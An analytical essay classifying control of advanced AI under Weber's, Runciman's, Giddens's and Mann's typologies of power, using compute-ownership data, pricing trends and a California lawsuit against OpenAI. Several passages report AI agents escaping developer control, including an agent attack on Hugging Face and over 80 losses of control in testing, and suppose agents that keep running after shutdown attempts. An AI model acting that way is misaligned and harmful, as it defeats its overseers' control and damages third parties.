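# Advanced AI in Weber's, Runciman's and Giddens's Typologies of Power

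## What is being classified, and what would make it a distinct kind of power?

A typology of power is a scheme that sorts the means, positions or organisations through which people get others to act or get things done. Four influential ones come from Max Weber (1864–1920), a founder of German sociology, the British sociologists W. G. Runciman and Anthony Giddens, and Michael Mann, a historical sociologist who traces power to four "sources". These writers had land, factories, churches, armies and government offices in mind. Advanced AI, meaning systems that can write software, prove theorems and work through long tasks with little supervision, came later, and nobody seems to have classified control of it under all four schemes. Doing so requires inference from what the theorists wrote about older things.

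### What power is, and why anyone sorts it

*The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) defines power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship will be able to "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Weber's earlier *Class, Status, Party* uses nearly the same wording but explicitly includes people acting together, so a company or a government can hold power as well as a person.

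Power in Weber's sense means getting one's way even against resistance, and the resistance is easy to overlook with AI. When a laboratory's model proves a theorem, the laboratory has overcome a mathematical difficulty, not anyone's opposition. When it refuses the model to a customer who has nowhere else to go, it gets its way against somebody. In *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann distinguishes collective power, which people secure jointly through cooperation, from distributive power, which some people exercise over others. Most real relationships involve both. Employers and workers, for example, may be in conflict, but they have to cooperate to earn a living. A proof or a benchmark score is evidence of collective power at most. Collective power becomes power in Weber's sense only with something more, such as the ability to keep others out.

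Weber admitted that the clause "whatever that probability rests on" makes the definition very wide, since any conceivable quality of a person, or any combination of circumstances, might put someone in a position to impose their will. His examples of superiority that brings influence include erotic attractiveness and skill in sport. By that standard, control of AI can obviously be a basis of power, but saying so tells us very little. We need a typology to identify what sort of basis it is, and hence who tends to get it, what they can do with it, and how other people can take it away or resist it.

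Weber wrote that choosing one basis for classifying authority over another "can only be justified by its results", and he disclaimed any idea that a conceptual scheme could exhaust historical reality. This suggests that a separate category for AI should help explain something the existing categories leave unexplained. Novelty or capability alone would not be enough. A chapter in *Global Powers* (2016), a collection of essays on Mann's work, expands his four sources of power to six, two of them "natural" and "artefactual". AI would presumably count as artefactual, but so would the printing press, the steam engine and everything else humans make, so the category would not distinguish AI from other technologies.

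### Four schemes that sort different things

Weber's categories are class, status and party, which are roughly position in the market, social honour, and groups organised to gain influence. He called them "phenomena of the distribution of power within a community", so he was sorting positions and groups of people. Runciman, in the *Preface* to the second volume of *A Treatise on Social Theory* (1989), distinguishes kinds of society by how they distribute the means of production, persuasion and coercion. Giddens, in *The Constitution of Society* (1984), sorts resources, which he treats as the media through which people exercise power, not as power itself. Allocative resources come from control of material things, and authoritative resources from coordinating what people do. Mann's (1986) four sources are ideological, economic, military and political power. Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory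 of Power*, quotes him describing them as overlapping networks of social interaction that are also organisations.

For example, Runciman would classify a cotton mill as a means of production, and Giddens would classify it as an allocative resource. Weber would classify the mill's owner rather than the mill, according to what owning it allows him to do in the market. Mann would classify industrial capitalism, the organisation of economic power that brings the mill its labour, cotton and buyers. These answers don't contradict one another, so if the four schemes appear to disagree about AI, the first step is to check whether they are being applied to the same thing.

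### The four parts of control of AI

"Control of advanced AI" needs similar care, because it can mean holding any of four things:

- the chips and data centres that train and run the models;
- the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training (whoever has a copy and enough hardware can run the model);
- the right to set a model's behaviour and decide who may use it;
- the running of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction.

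In late 2026 these parts are mostly controlled by different parties. The hardware belongs largely to a few very big companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The developers do hold the weights of their own models, and with them the right to decide how a model is trained to behave and to refuse customers. Google and Meta come closest to controlling all the parts. Some developers publish their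 weights, and after that anyone with the hardware can run the model and alter its behaviour. The running of agents is the most widely spread part, since any paying customer can do it, though usually on the developer's terms and a cloud company's machines.

A developer can use a great deal of computing power without owning it. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI could use computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, slightly more than Google DeepMind's 1.6 million, though the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order could be the reverse. The developer with perhaps the most computing power in the world was therefore renting it. Epoch AI estimates in a separate analysis that the leading developers together probably used under half of the world's AI computing power at that date. The rest of the chips were doing other work, so the 71% is not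 a share of advanced AI. Owning chips gives a company leverage over whoever needs them, but does not by itself give the company a leading model.

The models available to the public are also a poor guide to what the developers have. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a story on the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources to describe models that the two companies have built but not released. These are far stronger than the public ones, according to a summary of the story by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (2026). An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to set out a line of proof for the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped work out hundreds of mathematical proofs. The insiders are anonymous,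 but these public cases support their claims about capability. People in and around both companies are now debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did so, each developer would control the weights, access rules and operation of its strongest agents, and customers would have less control.

The word "control" needs qualification. According to IT之家, the same sources told Axios that constraining these models is very difficult, if not impossible, and that unreleased models played a part in several security incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weber defines power in terms of carrying out one's own will, so a company whose agents do something it did not want has a capability but, to that extent, lacks the corresponding power.

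### Three tests, with an army and a tank

"Distinct" is ambiguous, and three tests help to clarify it. One test comes out of Mann's work, but none of the four theorists lists the three in this form.

The category test is whether control of AI fits entirely within a scheme's existing categories. Control of tanks does, because a tank is a means of coercion, or of military power in Mann's terms, and any typology that includes force already covers it. The tank changed how armies fought, and may have changed who won, without requiring a new category. AI could likewise be enormously important without changing any typology's list of categories.

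Armies are a harder case because most theorists treat them as part of the state. Mann does not, and Domhoff gives Mann's historical reasons. The earliest states had little or no military capability, and most later ones did not control all the armed forces in the territory they claimed. Some conquering armies answered to no state in their place of origin. Even an army officially under the government is usually separate enough from other state institutions for its leaders to overthrow the politicians. Classifying armies as part of the state therefore leaves no clear place for guerrillas, independent conquerors and military coups. Events involving AI would justify a new category if the old categories similarly could not describe them without strain.

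Control of AI passes the independence test if its holder can use it without relying on another kind of power. The owner of a tank needs a crew, fuel and spare parts, which somebody has to pay for or command. An army can meet some of its own needs by force. Domhoff notes that until very recently an army could carry only enough food for a march of 50 to 60 miles, and on long campaigns it had to rely on the local countryside, which its soldiers could plunder.

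No kind of power is completely independent, so a proposed new kind should be judged against the recognised ones. Mann claims only relative autonomy for his own four sources, each of which has always presupposed the others. He thinks science has less autonomy than these. The sociologist Ralph Schroeder proposed it as a third major autonomous structure of modern societies, alongside market capitalism and the state. Mann grants that science has hugely increased collective power, but he finds very little distributive power in it, because scientists create great techniques and then mostly put them at the service of others. His example is nuclear power, which came under the control of economic, political and military power holders. AI developers have also made a technique that many others want, but unlike the scientists, they sell it and can refuse to do so.

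The organisation test, which comes from Mann, is whether control of AI has its own organisations pursuing their own aims. A tank would fail this test because it is only a means of military power. It has no purposes of its own, so a captured tank works about as well for its captors as it did for its owners. An army would pass because it is an organisation that uses such means. It has ranks, discipline, careers and interests, and its officers may want things that neither the government nor the taxpayers want.

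An organisation can be distinct even when other groups use all the same means. Mann (1984) argued this about the state in *The autonomous power of the state*. The state uses military, economic and ideological techniques, as other groups do, "adding no fourth means peculiar to itself". It is distinct in form, because it alone is centralised over a bounded territory in which it has authoritative power. Mann contrasts it with General Motors, which rules the assembly of cars and some of the economic prospects of its employees, stockholders and customers, but not the territory around Detroit.

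Techniques rarely stay with the organisation that invented them. Writing in Mesopotamia began with scribes at the temple storehouses of city-states, who used it to record ownership and debts, and at first it strengthened the state. By around 1000 BC, with simpler alphabets and parchment, Mann finds peasant traders, village priests and trading peoples leading its development, and their power came to rival that of the despotic empires. If AI spreads in the same way, a laboratory's lead in the technique will be a poor guide to who holds power later. The comparison is not conclusive, because literacy took many centuries to spread beyond the state, and AI, unlike reading, requires data centres.

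The General Motors example also shows why AI should not pass the organisation test merely because AI companies exist and have aims. Car companies exist and have aims too, and Mann counts them as economic power. An AI laboratory would need a form or purpose that distinguishes it from other firms, as territory distinguishes the state from a corporation.

The organisation test also fits some of the schemes less well than others. Runciman and Giddens classify the things that organisations use, so an entirely new kind of organisation could develop around AI without adding an entry to either of their lists.

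## How does Mann's scheme classify control of AI?

Mann offers a precedent for giving AI its own place in a typology of power, because he added a fourth source when three-part schemes seemed to explain the nuclear arms race badly. While teaching theory at the University of Essex, he compared Weber's class, status and party with the economic, political and ideological levels that structural Marxists found in Marx. He thought the arms race had more in common with earlier contests between great powers, whereas many of his friends on the left explained it as a product of the struggle between capitalism and communism. In *An interview with Michael Mann*, he told Adereth that his involvement in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament had persuaded him to separate military power from political power.

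### Four needs and four kinds of organisation

In Mann's account, people gain power by organising others to meet a need. The need helps explain why people join the organisation or put up with it, and the form of the organisation determines how far its leaders' power reaches. Schroeder concludes in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book of essays on Mann, that ideology has no effect without a network or an organisation to carry it.

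Mann describes organisations with two pairs of terms. Extensive power reaches many people over a large area, though it may require little of each. Intensive power gets a high level of commitment from the people it reaches, however few. Authoritative power works through definite commands that people consciously obey. Diffused power spreads without orders, as when a rise in the price of bread changes what thousands of households eat. The pairs combine in four ways. A regiment is intensive and authoritative, and an empire held together by soldiers is extensive and authoritative. A world market is extensive and diffused, and a general strike that spreads from factory to factory is intensive and diffused.

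The table below draws on *Sources of power*, a set of lecture notes on Mann's first volume, and on *Michael Mann on power* (2013), a blog post that reproduces the definitions from his third volume.

| Source | Need | Usual form of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Meaning, shared norms and ritual | Mostly diffused, with authoritative bodies such as churches |
| Economic | Extracting, transforming, distributing and consuming the products of nature | Diffused in markets, authoritative inside corporations |
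| Military | Organised physical defence | Authoritative and intensive, but also extensive |
| Political | Order through central regulation of a territory | Authoritative |

Mann originally defined military power in terms of "concentrated coercion", but he decided this was too weak, because a worker threatened with dismissal also faces coercion, and replaced it with "the social organization of concentrated lethal violence". An AI developer that threatens to cut off a customer is therefore not using military power, and neither is a hacker who shuts down a company's computers without killing anyone. Mann reserves political power for states, because of their centralised control of a territory, so an AI company that enforces the same rules on customers in many countries does not have it.

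The four sources constantly mix. Mann calls this "the promiscuity of organizations and functions", a phrase Domhoff quotes in the extract that forms the P2P Foundation's *Four Power Networks Theory of Michael Mann*. Medieval European states were narrowly political and autonomous, while states in modern capitalist societies are both political and economic, and usually not autonomous. One kind of power can also produce another. European forces used lethal violence to win monopolies of land and trade overseas, and Mann argues that these monopolies reshaped the international economy. If an AI company used its profits to gain influence over a government, Mann could describe that as economic power turning into political power, without adding a fifth source.

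He also expects new organisations to appear unplanned. Established institutions never cover social life completely, so people pursue their aims in the gaps within and between them, and some of the networks they build there grow into rivals of the old institutions. Mann calls this "interstitial" emergence. AI laboratories fit the description fairly well. OpenAI, for example, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, somewhere between academic science and the software industry. But Mann thinks that what emerges in the gaps is usually a new arrangement of the existing sources of power. Luther's theology started as a response to disputes within the Catholic Church, and Mann holds that it became important to world history only when it became linked to capitalism and to shifts in geopolitical power. He classifies Protestantism as ideological power, although it was new and had enormous effects.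 His scheme therefore already allows for the newness of the laboratories.

### The dispute over military power

Schroeder calls the separation of military from political power contentious. The sociologist Gianfranco Poggi would keep the military inside the state. As Mann reports his objection, physical force lies behind law and regulation, and Poggi associates lethality, fear and terror with states rather than with militaries. The historian Perry Anderson instead questioned political power as a distinct source, arguing that the state has no distinctive power of its own because its power rests on a mixture of force and belief.

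Mann replies to Poggi that most governing involves very little killing. Police facing a riot may start with tactics that injure people but rarely kill them. Mixed units of police and soldiers may then fire into the air or use tear gas and rubber bullets, and if that fails, the army takes over with lethal force. Mann sees this as a movement from political to military power. He accepts that the two powers fused in the Nazi and Stalinist regimes, but points out that economic and political power also fused in the Soviet state, and nobody concludes from this that the distinction between them is useless. His examples of armed forces outside state control include feudal levies, knightly orders and the private army of the British East India Company. Armies can also conquer new territory, whereas political power can only rule within a territory.

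Mann's answer to Anderson is more useful for thinking about AI, because it concerns dependence. Anderson had pointed out that political regulation is hardly conceivable without arms, revenue and legitimacy. Mann agrees, and says that particular combinations of ideological, economic and military power created states in the first place. But once states existed, they had "emergent" properties, effects that can't be reduced to the powers that created them. The most important was that they "caged" much of social life inside their borders. A kind of power can therefore depend on the others for its origin and upkeep and still count as a source.

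*The Old Question*, Runciman's 1987 review of Mann's first volume, opens with a different issue, Mann's method. Runciman writes that Mann places himself midway between narrative history and the testing of a general theory, and so risks attack from one side for potted history and from the other for theory that isn't abstract enough. Mann later reported that both sides had criticized him, and he rejected both criticisms. He answered that facts make no sense without theory, and that social scientists who look for universal laws always produce theories simpler than real societies.

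The disagreement over the number of sources is clearer in Runciman's *Treatise*. Anderson, reviewing it in the London Review of Books, calls Runciman a severe critic of Mann and reports that Runciman's theory has "three and only three sorts" of power, one of which is coercive. An army and a police force both supply coercion, so separating them would add nothing to Runciman's list. Mann's examples of armies without states don't really answer this, because they show only that military *organisations* can be separate from states. Runciman is classifying the means of power, and an army uses coercion whether or not it belongs to a state.

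The case for adding a source to a scheme like Mann's needs several kinds of evidence. Mann could point to societies in which one power existed without the other, to a distinct form of organisation, and to effects that the other sources did not explain. He also uses a causal criterion, that a source develops mostly from causes in its own past because its organisation has some autonomy. New military strategies, for example, arise mainly to counter earlier ones, and an explanation of the Industrial Revolution should consider late agrarian economies before religion or armies. Stephanson adds in *Empire Edgemanship* that Mann singled out his four sources for their "relatively hard and durable reality". AI companies have a very short history compared with armies, which have existed for thousands of years.

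### AI as a means of the four existing powers

Control of AI mostly fits Mann's categories. A developer that sells the work of its agents, or a cloud company that rents out chips, has economic power. The right to set a model's behaviour can bring ideological power, because many people may come to share the model's assumptions about what is true or reasonable. This influence would be largely diffused, since users absorb the assumptions without being ordered to. A company's rules about who may use its model are authoritative. A government that uses agents to administer its territory strengthens its political power, and an army that uses models to choose targets strengthens its military power. Mann likewise did not make literacy, coinage or fossil fuels separate sources of power, although these equally broad inventions extended what people could do collectively and almost never disappeared once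 adopted.

Technical knowledge is hard to place in Mann's scheme. A model that proves a theorem doesn't supply norms or ritual, and the theorem may have no buyer. The lecture notes define ideological power broadly enough to cover technical knowledge, as "the social organisation of knowledge and meaning", but the definition in Mann's third volume emphasises meaning, norms and ritual. Mann admits that he neglected the scientific revolution when he explained Europe's rise. He considers this a minor defect, because science depended on market incentives, on states and armies competing for technical advantage, and on religious ideas about discovering God's laws. Schroeder considers the problem bigger, because much of Mann's explanation of how the industrial revolutions greatly increased collective power rests on science and technology, which Schroeder describes as forces outside society. If AI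 systems take over most research, this weakness will matter more, and it will be harder to pass the category test using Mann's existing list.

The independence test gives a mixed result. AI development has a history of its own, since each generation of models builds on methods that worked in the last, and models increasingly write the code for their successors. But nobody could explain why the strongest models came from a handful of companies without referring to capital markets and the chip industry. OpenAI and Anthropic rent hardware with money from customers and investors, and if they stopped paying their cloud providers, they could not seize chips the way an army can seize food.

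The laboratories fail the organisation test because they are organised like other technology companies. They hire staff, sign contracts, raise capital and sell a service, so Mann would have little reason to treat them differently from General Motors.

### The argument that AI has become a centre of power

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) make the strongest opposing case in *The Digital Gorilla*. They argue that certain advanced AI systems are no longer only instruments of institutions but have become "de facto centers of power". They want policymakers to treat these systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their claim is about function, and they leave aside whether AI is conscious or has intentions. Their model is the corporation. The law came to recognise corporations as persons for practical reasons, when individuals and public authorities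 were already negotiating with them, regulating them and holding them accountable.

They hold that something functions as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around what it does and treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. For example, they see a bank that freezes an account flagged by a fraud-detection system as responding to another actor's decision. They also point out that organisations redesign their procedures around an AI system and train staff to work with it, until removing it would be very disruptive. This point comes closest in their argument to an emergent property in Mann's sense. States caged people who had once lived without them, and an embedded AI system could similarly constrain the organisation that chose to install it.

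However, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are adding to a list of actors, whereas Mann lists sources of power. They cite Mann in a separate list of five "modalities" of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Epistemic power concerns what people accept as fact, and narrative power concerns how they interpret it. AI exercises power through these five and has no modality of its own, so their argument supports the view that AI is a new holder of familiar kinds of power. They also deny that a market is an actor, since it has no organised centre to which anyone could attribute its decisions. Yet markets are one of the main forms of economic power for Mann, so something can carry a source of power without being an actor. Conversely, a corporation is an actor but not a source of power.

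Several of their examples also fit poorly with the requirement that others cannot easily override the system. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled, then abandoned the grades after a public outcry. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The authors use these cases to argue that AI's legitimacy is fragile and "entirely derivative", borrowed from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it. They are right in that people kept the power to withdraw the delegation. But both systems were narrow and could do nothing to prevent their own removal, so they are a poor guide to how easily an organisation could replace thousands of agents that do much of its daily work.

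A fifth source of power might also be found in people's reasons for giving up decisions. Bar-Yam (2018), in *Power and leadership*, justifies Mann's four types by the motives people have for letting others decide, so a fifth type would need a fifth motive. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think that people delegate to AI because it is efficient and seems neutral and objective. Saving time and money is an economic motive, and faith in an impartial authority looks ideological. People may also hand over a decision because they expect the AI to make a better one, but patients have long deferred to doctors for the same reason.

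Even if AI systems were independent centres of power, that would not make *control* of them a fifth source, because a company has less power over agents that do not do what it wants.

### OpenAI and the State of California

A current lawsuit can help compare the two views. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The suit followed the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its precautions. He also states that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

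Bonta holds OpenAI responsible for the attack. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and says the attack was entirely foreseeable, given how OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous. He says the company ignored a duty that AI developers have "like any business". Both named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC (a public benefit corporation), are legal persons only because the law allows people to create them. Courts also enforce the contracts under which OpenAI rents its chips. A judge could act on the company's money and managers without having to deal with the agents at all. A heavy penalty or a ban on some kinds of testing could also make investors less willing to pay for the next model.

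The same complaint contains some evidence for the laboratories' autonomy. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a small amount of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, the state needs OpenAI's cooperation to find out what the company's agents have done. That gives OpenAI leverage, but tobacco companies also kept what they knew from regulators, and this was an ordinary use of corporate power.

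The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. So far the suit shows that a state is willing to assert authority over a leading developer, but not whether the developer will comply. Even if it did, control of AI could still count as a separate source of power under Mann's criteria, since he counts states as a source even though they depend on soldiers and taxes. The stronger reason not to add a fifth source is that OpenAI's market power, its influence on what people believe, and its dealings with governments still adequately explain its position.

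### When AI would count as a fifth source

As of late 2026, control of AI strengthens all four of Mann's sources and is not a fifth. This could change if organisations built around AI could secure chips, electricity and protection on their own terms, and if they took a form that companies, states, armies and churches do not have. They would also need to appear in more than one kind of society, as armies without states did, and their growth would have to come mainly from earlier AI. Bonta describes AI developers as rapidly seeking "recursive self-improvement", in which models build the next generation of models. Success would largely meet Mann's causal criterion, but not fully while the models still needed other companies' factories to make their chips.

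Suppose a court ordered a developer to shut down its agents and the developer refused. If the government gave way because the economy could not do without the company's services, the company would have won through economic power, as a bank does when it is too big to fail. If the government gave way because the company controlled lethal weapons, that would be military power. If the agents kept running after the company, the owners of the hardware and the government had all tried to stop them, the company would no longer hold the power, and Mann's scheme would have much more trouble classifying the case.

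A fifth source in human hands would probably look different. All four of Mann's sources work by organising people, so their holders need many believers, workers, soldiers or officials to cooperate. Someone who had AI agents and machines that could do nearly all of this work, and could maintain them without outside help, would have a kind of power that depended on hardly anyone's cooperation.

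## Does control of AI confer class, status or party power in Weber's sense?

Mann starts from organisations, while Weber's class, status and party describe where people stand in a community. To apply these terms to AI, we have to ask what control of AI does for founders, cloud companies, customers, and workers whose skills the models now match. One person can be strong in one respect and weak in another, like Weber's examples of the American political boss and the big speculator, who have plenty of power but deliberately forgo social honour.

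### Class depends on a market

In Weber's definition, people share a class situation when they have in common a specific cause of their life chances, that cause consists purely of economic interests in goods and income, and it works through the commodity or labour market. By life chances he means the goods people can get, their living conditions and their experiences. People in the same class situation need not know one another or feel any solidarity. Two programmers in different countries share a class situation if their fees fall because their clients now use the same AI model. Weber thought that whether such people act together depends partly on how clearly they can see what caused their situation. A programmer who loses a contract may not know whether the cause was an AI model, a recession or a cheaper rival.

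The market condition matters most for AI. Weber calls slaves a status group rather than a class, because their fate does not depend on what they can do with goods or services of their own in a market. Among cattle breeders, he says, simply owning the herd puts slaves and serfs in the owner's power, but he treats this as only a forerunner of class. In his account, class struggles begin in cities with a credit market, where a rich few monopolise lending. A company could therefore have great power over people through something it owns without having class power over them, if no market connected it to them.

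AI agents do not form a class on this definition either. They sell nothing on their own behalf, and the income from their work goes to whoever runs them. Weber lists slaves, along with mines and cattle, among the things a person can own, and from the owner's point of view an AI agent belongs on that list too.

Weber points out that people with only their labour to offer on the market have to sell it to live, while property owners who don't need a particular deal can hold out for a better one. Anthropic is in a fairly good position to hold out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it has $131 billion on hand. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending grows about fourfold a year.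 If Anthropic sold nothing and its spending kept growing at that rate, computing alone would use up the money in a little over a year. If it froze its spending instead, the money would last about three years, but its models would be far behind by then.

### Is a model property or a monopoly?

Chips and data centres are property that their owners rent out, much as landlords rent out buildings. This puts the owners close to Weber's class of rentiers, while the developers who rent from them are closer to his entrepreneurs. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic's filing discloses $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Commitments this large give the owners a strong hold over the developer, but the owners would also have trouble finding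 another tenant of that size.

Model weights differ from warehouses or land because anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost. A copy has market value only as long as others lack one, so the developer in effect owns the ability to exclude others. Weber's list of property covers this, since it includes "transferable monopolies of any kind" along with warehouses, land and money. In his scheme, then, a monopoly that someone can sell is a kind of property, and how much class power it brings depends on how long it lasts.

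The advantage from controlling AI at any fixed level of performance doesn't last long. Roodman found in *The plunging price of thought* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the same work for Epoch AI, give the example of a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

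The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, compared with 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. This is only one possible explanation, but the pattern is what one would expect from a short-lived monopoly.

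Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, end the exclusion. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months from Epoch AI, and its own estimate, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, is 4.4 months.

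A developer can exclude everyone from a new model's level of performance only until an open-weight model matches it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and Raschka finds that several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at launch. A patent, by comparison, usually lasts 20 years. The price of a new model's level of performance may also fall by more than half in the first three months, though Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, objected that investors have been paying for some of the price cuts by covering the companies' losses. That could be true of some companies, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Even if subsidies explained a tenfold fall in the science exam's price,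 a 70-fold fall would remain unexplained.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because those developers' own models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of capability. This is a good reason to expect the leaders to keep their customers. However, a company that keeps its customers by cutting prices has less of a monopoly than one whose customers have no alternative.

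Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from the small lead of the best models that companies will find it hard to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. To go on charging a premium, they have to build better models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' software. Building better models is expensive: Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in the whole of 2023, and now spends more than twenty times that in a quarter. The lasting class advantage therefore depends less on owning a leading model today than on being able to pay to replace it every few months. This fits Weber's view that the propertied have a monopoly on turning a fortune into capital, and with it the chance to become entrepreneurs.

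### When the owner won't sell

OpenAI and Anthropic employees are already debating whether to keep future models for internal use. The kind of power this would give a company, in Weber's terms, would depend on how it used the model.

A developer that withholds its newest AI might be waiting for a better price. Weber describes how the poor of antiquity and the Middle Ages protested against people who raised prices, above all the price of bread, by buying up goods early or keeping them off the market. Such withholding is class power in its plainest form, because the market makes it profitable. It works best when buyers can't do without the goods and can't get them elsewhere. Customers who need the newest level of AI are often in this position, while the previous level is available from other suppliers.

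A company might also keep the model to itself and sell what the model makes, such as software, drugs or designs, in competition with its former customers. This is still class power, since the return comes through the market, but it now affects everyone in the industries the company enters. The company could also use the model to improve its own AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having models improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A model used only to improve its successor would never reach a customer, but it could determine which company had the best product a year later.

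If the holder of a withheld model used it only outside the market, the case would look more like the cattle owner's. Suppose a company used its agents to supply its own needs and learn its opponents' plans, and sold nothing. What it owned would give it power over others, but the people affected would not be its customers, competitors or employees. Weber recognised this kind of power but did not count it as class power.

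Withholding models would also make the usual measure of the gap misleading. Raschka compares open-weight models with closed models that the public can use, and notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leading developers stopped releasing their best models, open-weight models would soon match the last public closed models, and the measured gap would disappear even though the real gap might be growing.

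Weber considered the price of labour the central issue of modern class struggle, and AI makes some workers compete with a machine on price. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), a young mathematician imagines a university administrator choosing between a year's grant for a postdoc and an allowance of AI use at a twentieth of the price. The lower quality of AI's work still protects some jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

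Weber also observed that workers direct their anger at the manufacturers and executives they bargain with, and hardly at all at the shareholders and bankers who collect more of the profit. If this held for AI, workers would be more hostile to employers who replace staff than to the cloud companies that earn the rent. The survey answers only partly fit this pattern. Several respondents blame administrators, "bean counters" in one case, but others are just as angry with the AI companies, with which they have never bargained.

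If AI eventually did most paid work, many people might live on payments from a government or a company. Those who looked for work and found none would still belong to a class in Weber's sense, because he includes lack of property and lack of saleable skills in class situation. But if their income no longer depended on the market at all, their economic position would depend on who set the payments and by what rules, and Weber's concept of class explains little about that.

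### Status, honour and the people who have expertise

Weber defines a status situation as any typical part of people's fate that depends on how much honour others give them. Groups that share one are called *Stände* in German, a word that can also mean estates, and *The distribution of power within the community* (2010), a translation of Weber, leaves it in German. Members of a status group are expected to live in a particular way. They also limit who may mix with them socially, and in the extreme case marry only one another, which Weber calls closure. Closure usually begins with what he calls usurpation, when people such as the "First Families of Virginia" claim special honour and others come to accept the claim. If the distribution of economic power stays stable for long enough, such a convention can become a legal privilege.

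Honour brings material advantages. Weber describes status groups that monopolise certain offices, trades and estates, and he thinks such monopolies are the most effective motive for excluding outsiders. He also counts an occupational group as a status group, because its claim to honour normally rests on the way of life that goes with the work. Academic mathematicians fit this well. They train for years, attend seminars, share ideas about what makes a proof good, and have permanent posts open only to people with the right record.

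Weber predicted that status would matter more when the ways of getting and distributing goods are fairly stable. He thought that every technological upheaval threatens status and pushes class into the foreground, and that honour regains its importance when change slows down. If he was right, money should now confer some of the power that reputation used to confer, since the present is a time of upheaval.

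The mathematicians' survey offers some evidence. Brandenberger and colleagues at MIT ran it as a Google form from September 17 to October 8, 2026, and asked colleagues at other universities to share it. It also spread by word of mouth and through conference group chats. The 268 respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Of the 266 who answered a question about their future, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) also reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

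These figures can't support a precise estimate for young mathematicians in general. People chose whether to respond, nobody knows how many saw the form, and the most worried may have been the most likely to respond. There was no earlier round to compare with, and no comparison group of older mathematicians or researchers from other fields. The authors say the survey is not a rigorous scientific data collection effort. The timing matters too, because almost everyone answered before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems. The interviews in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* give a different impression. The writer spoke with more than 20 mathematicians, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors, and found many of them optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near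 future.

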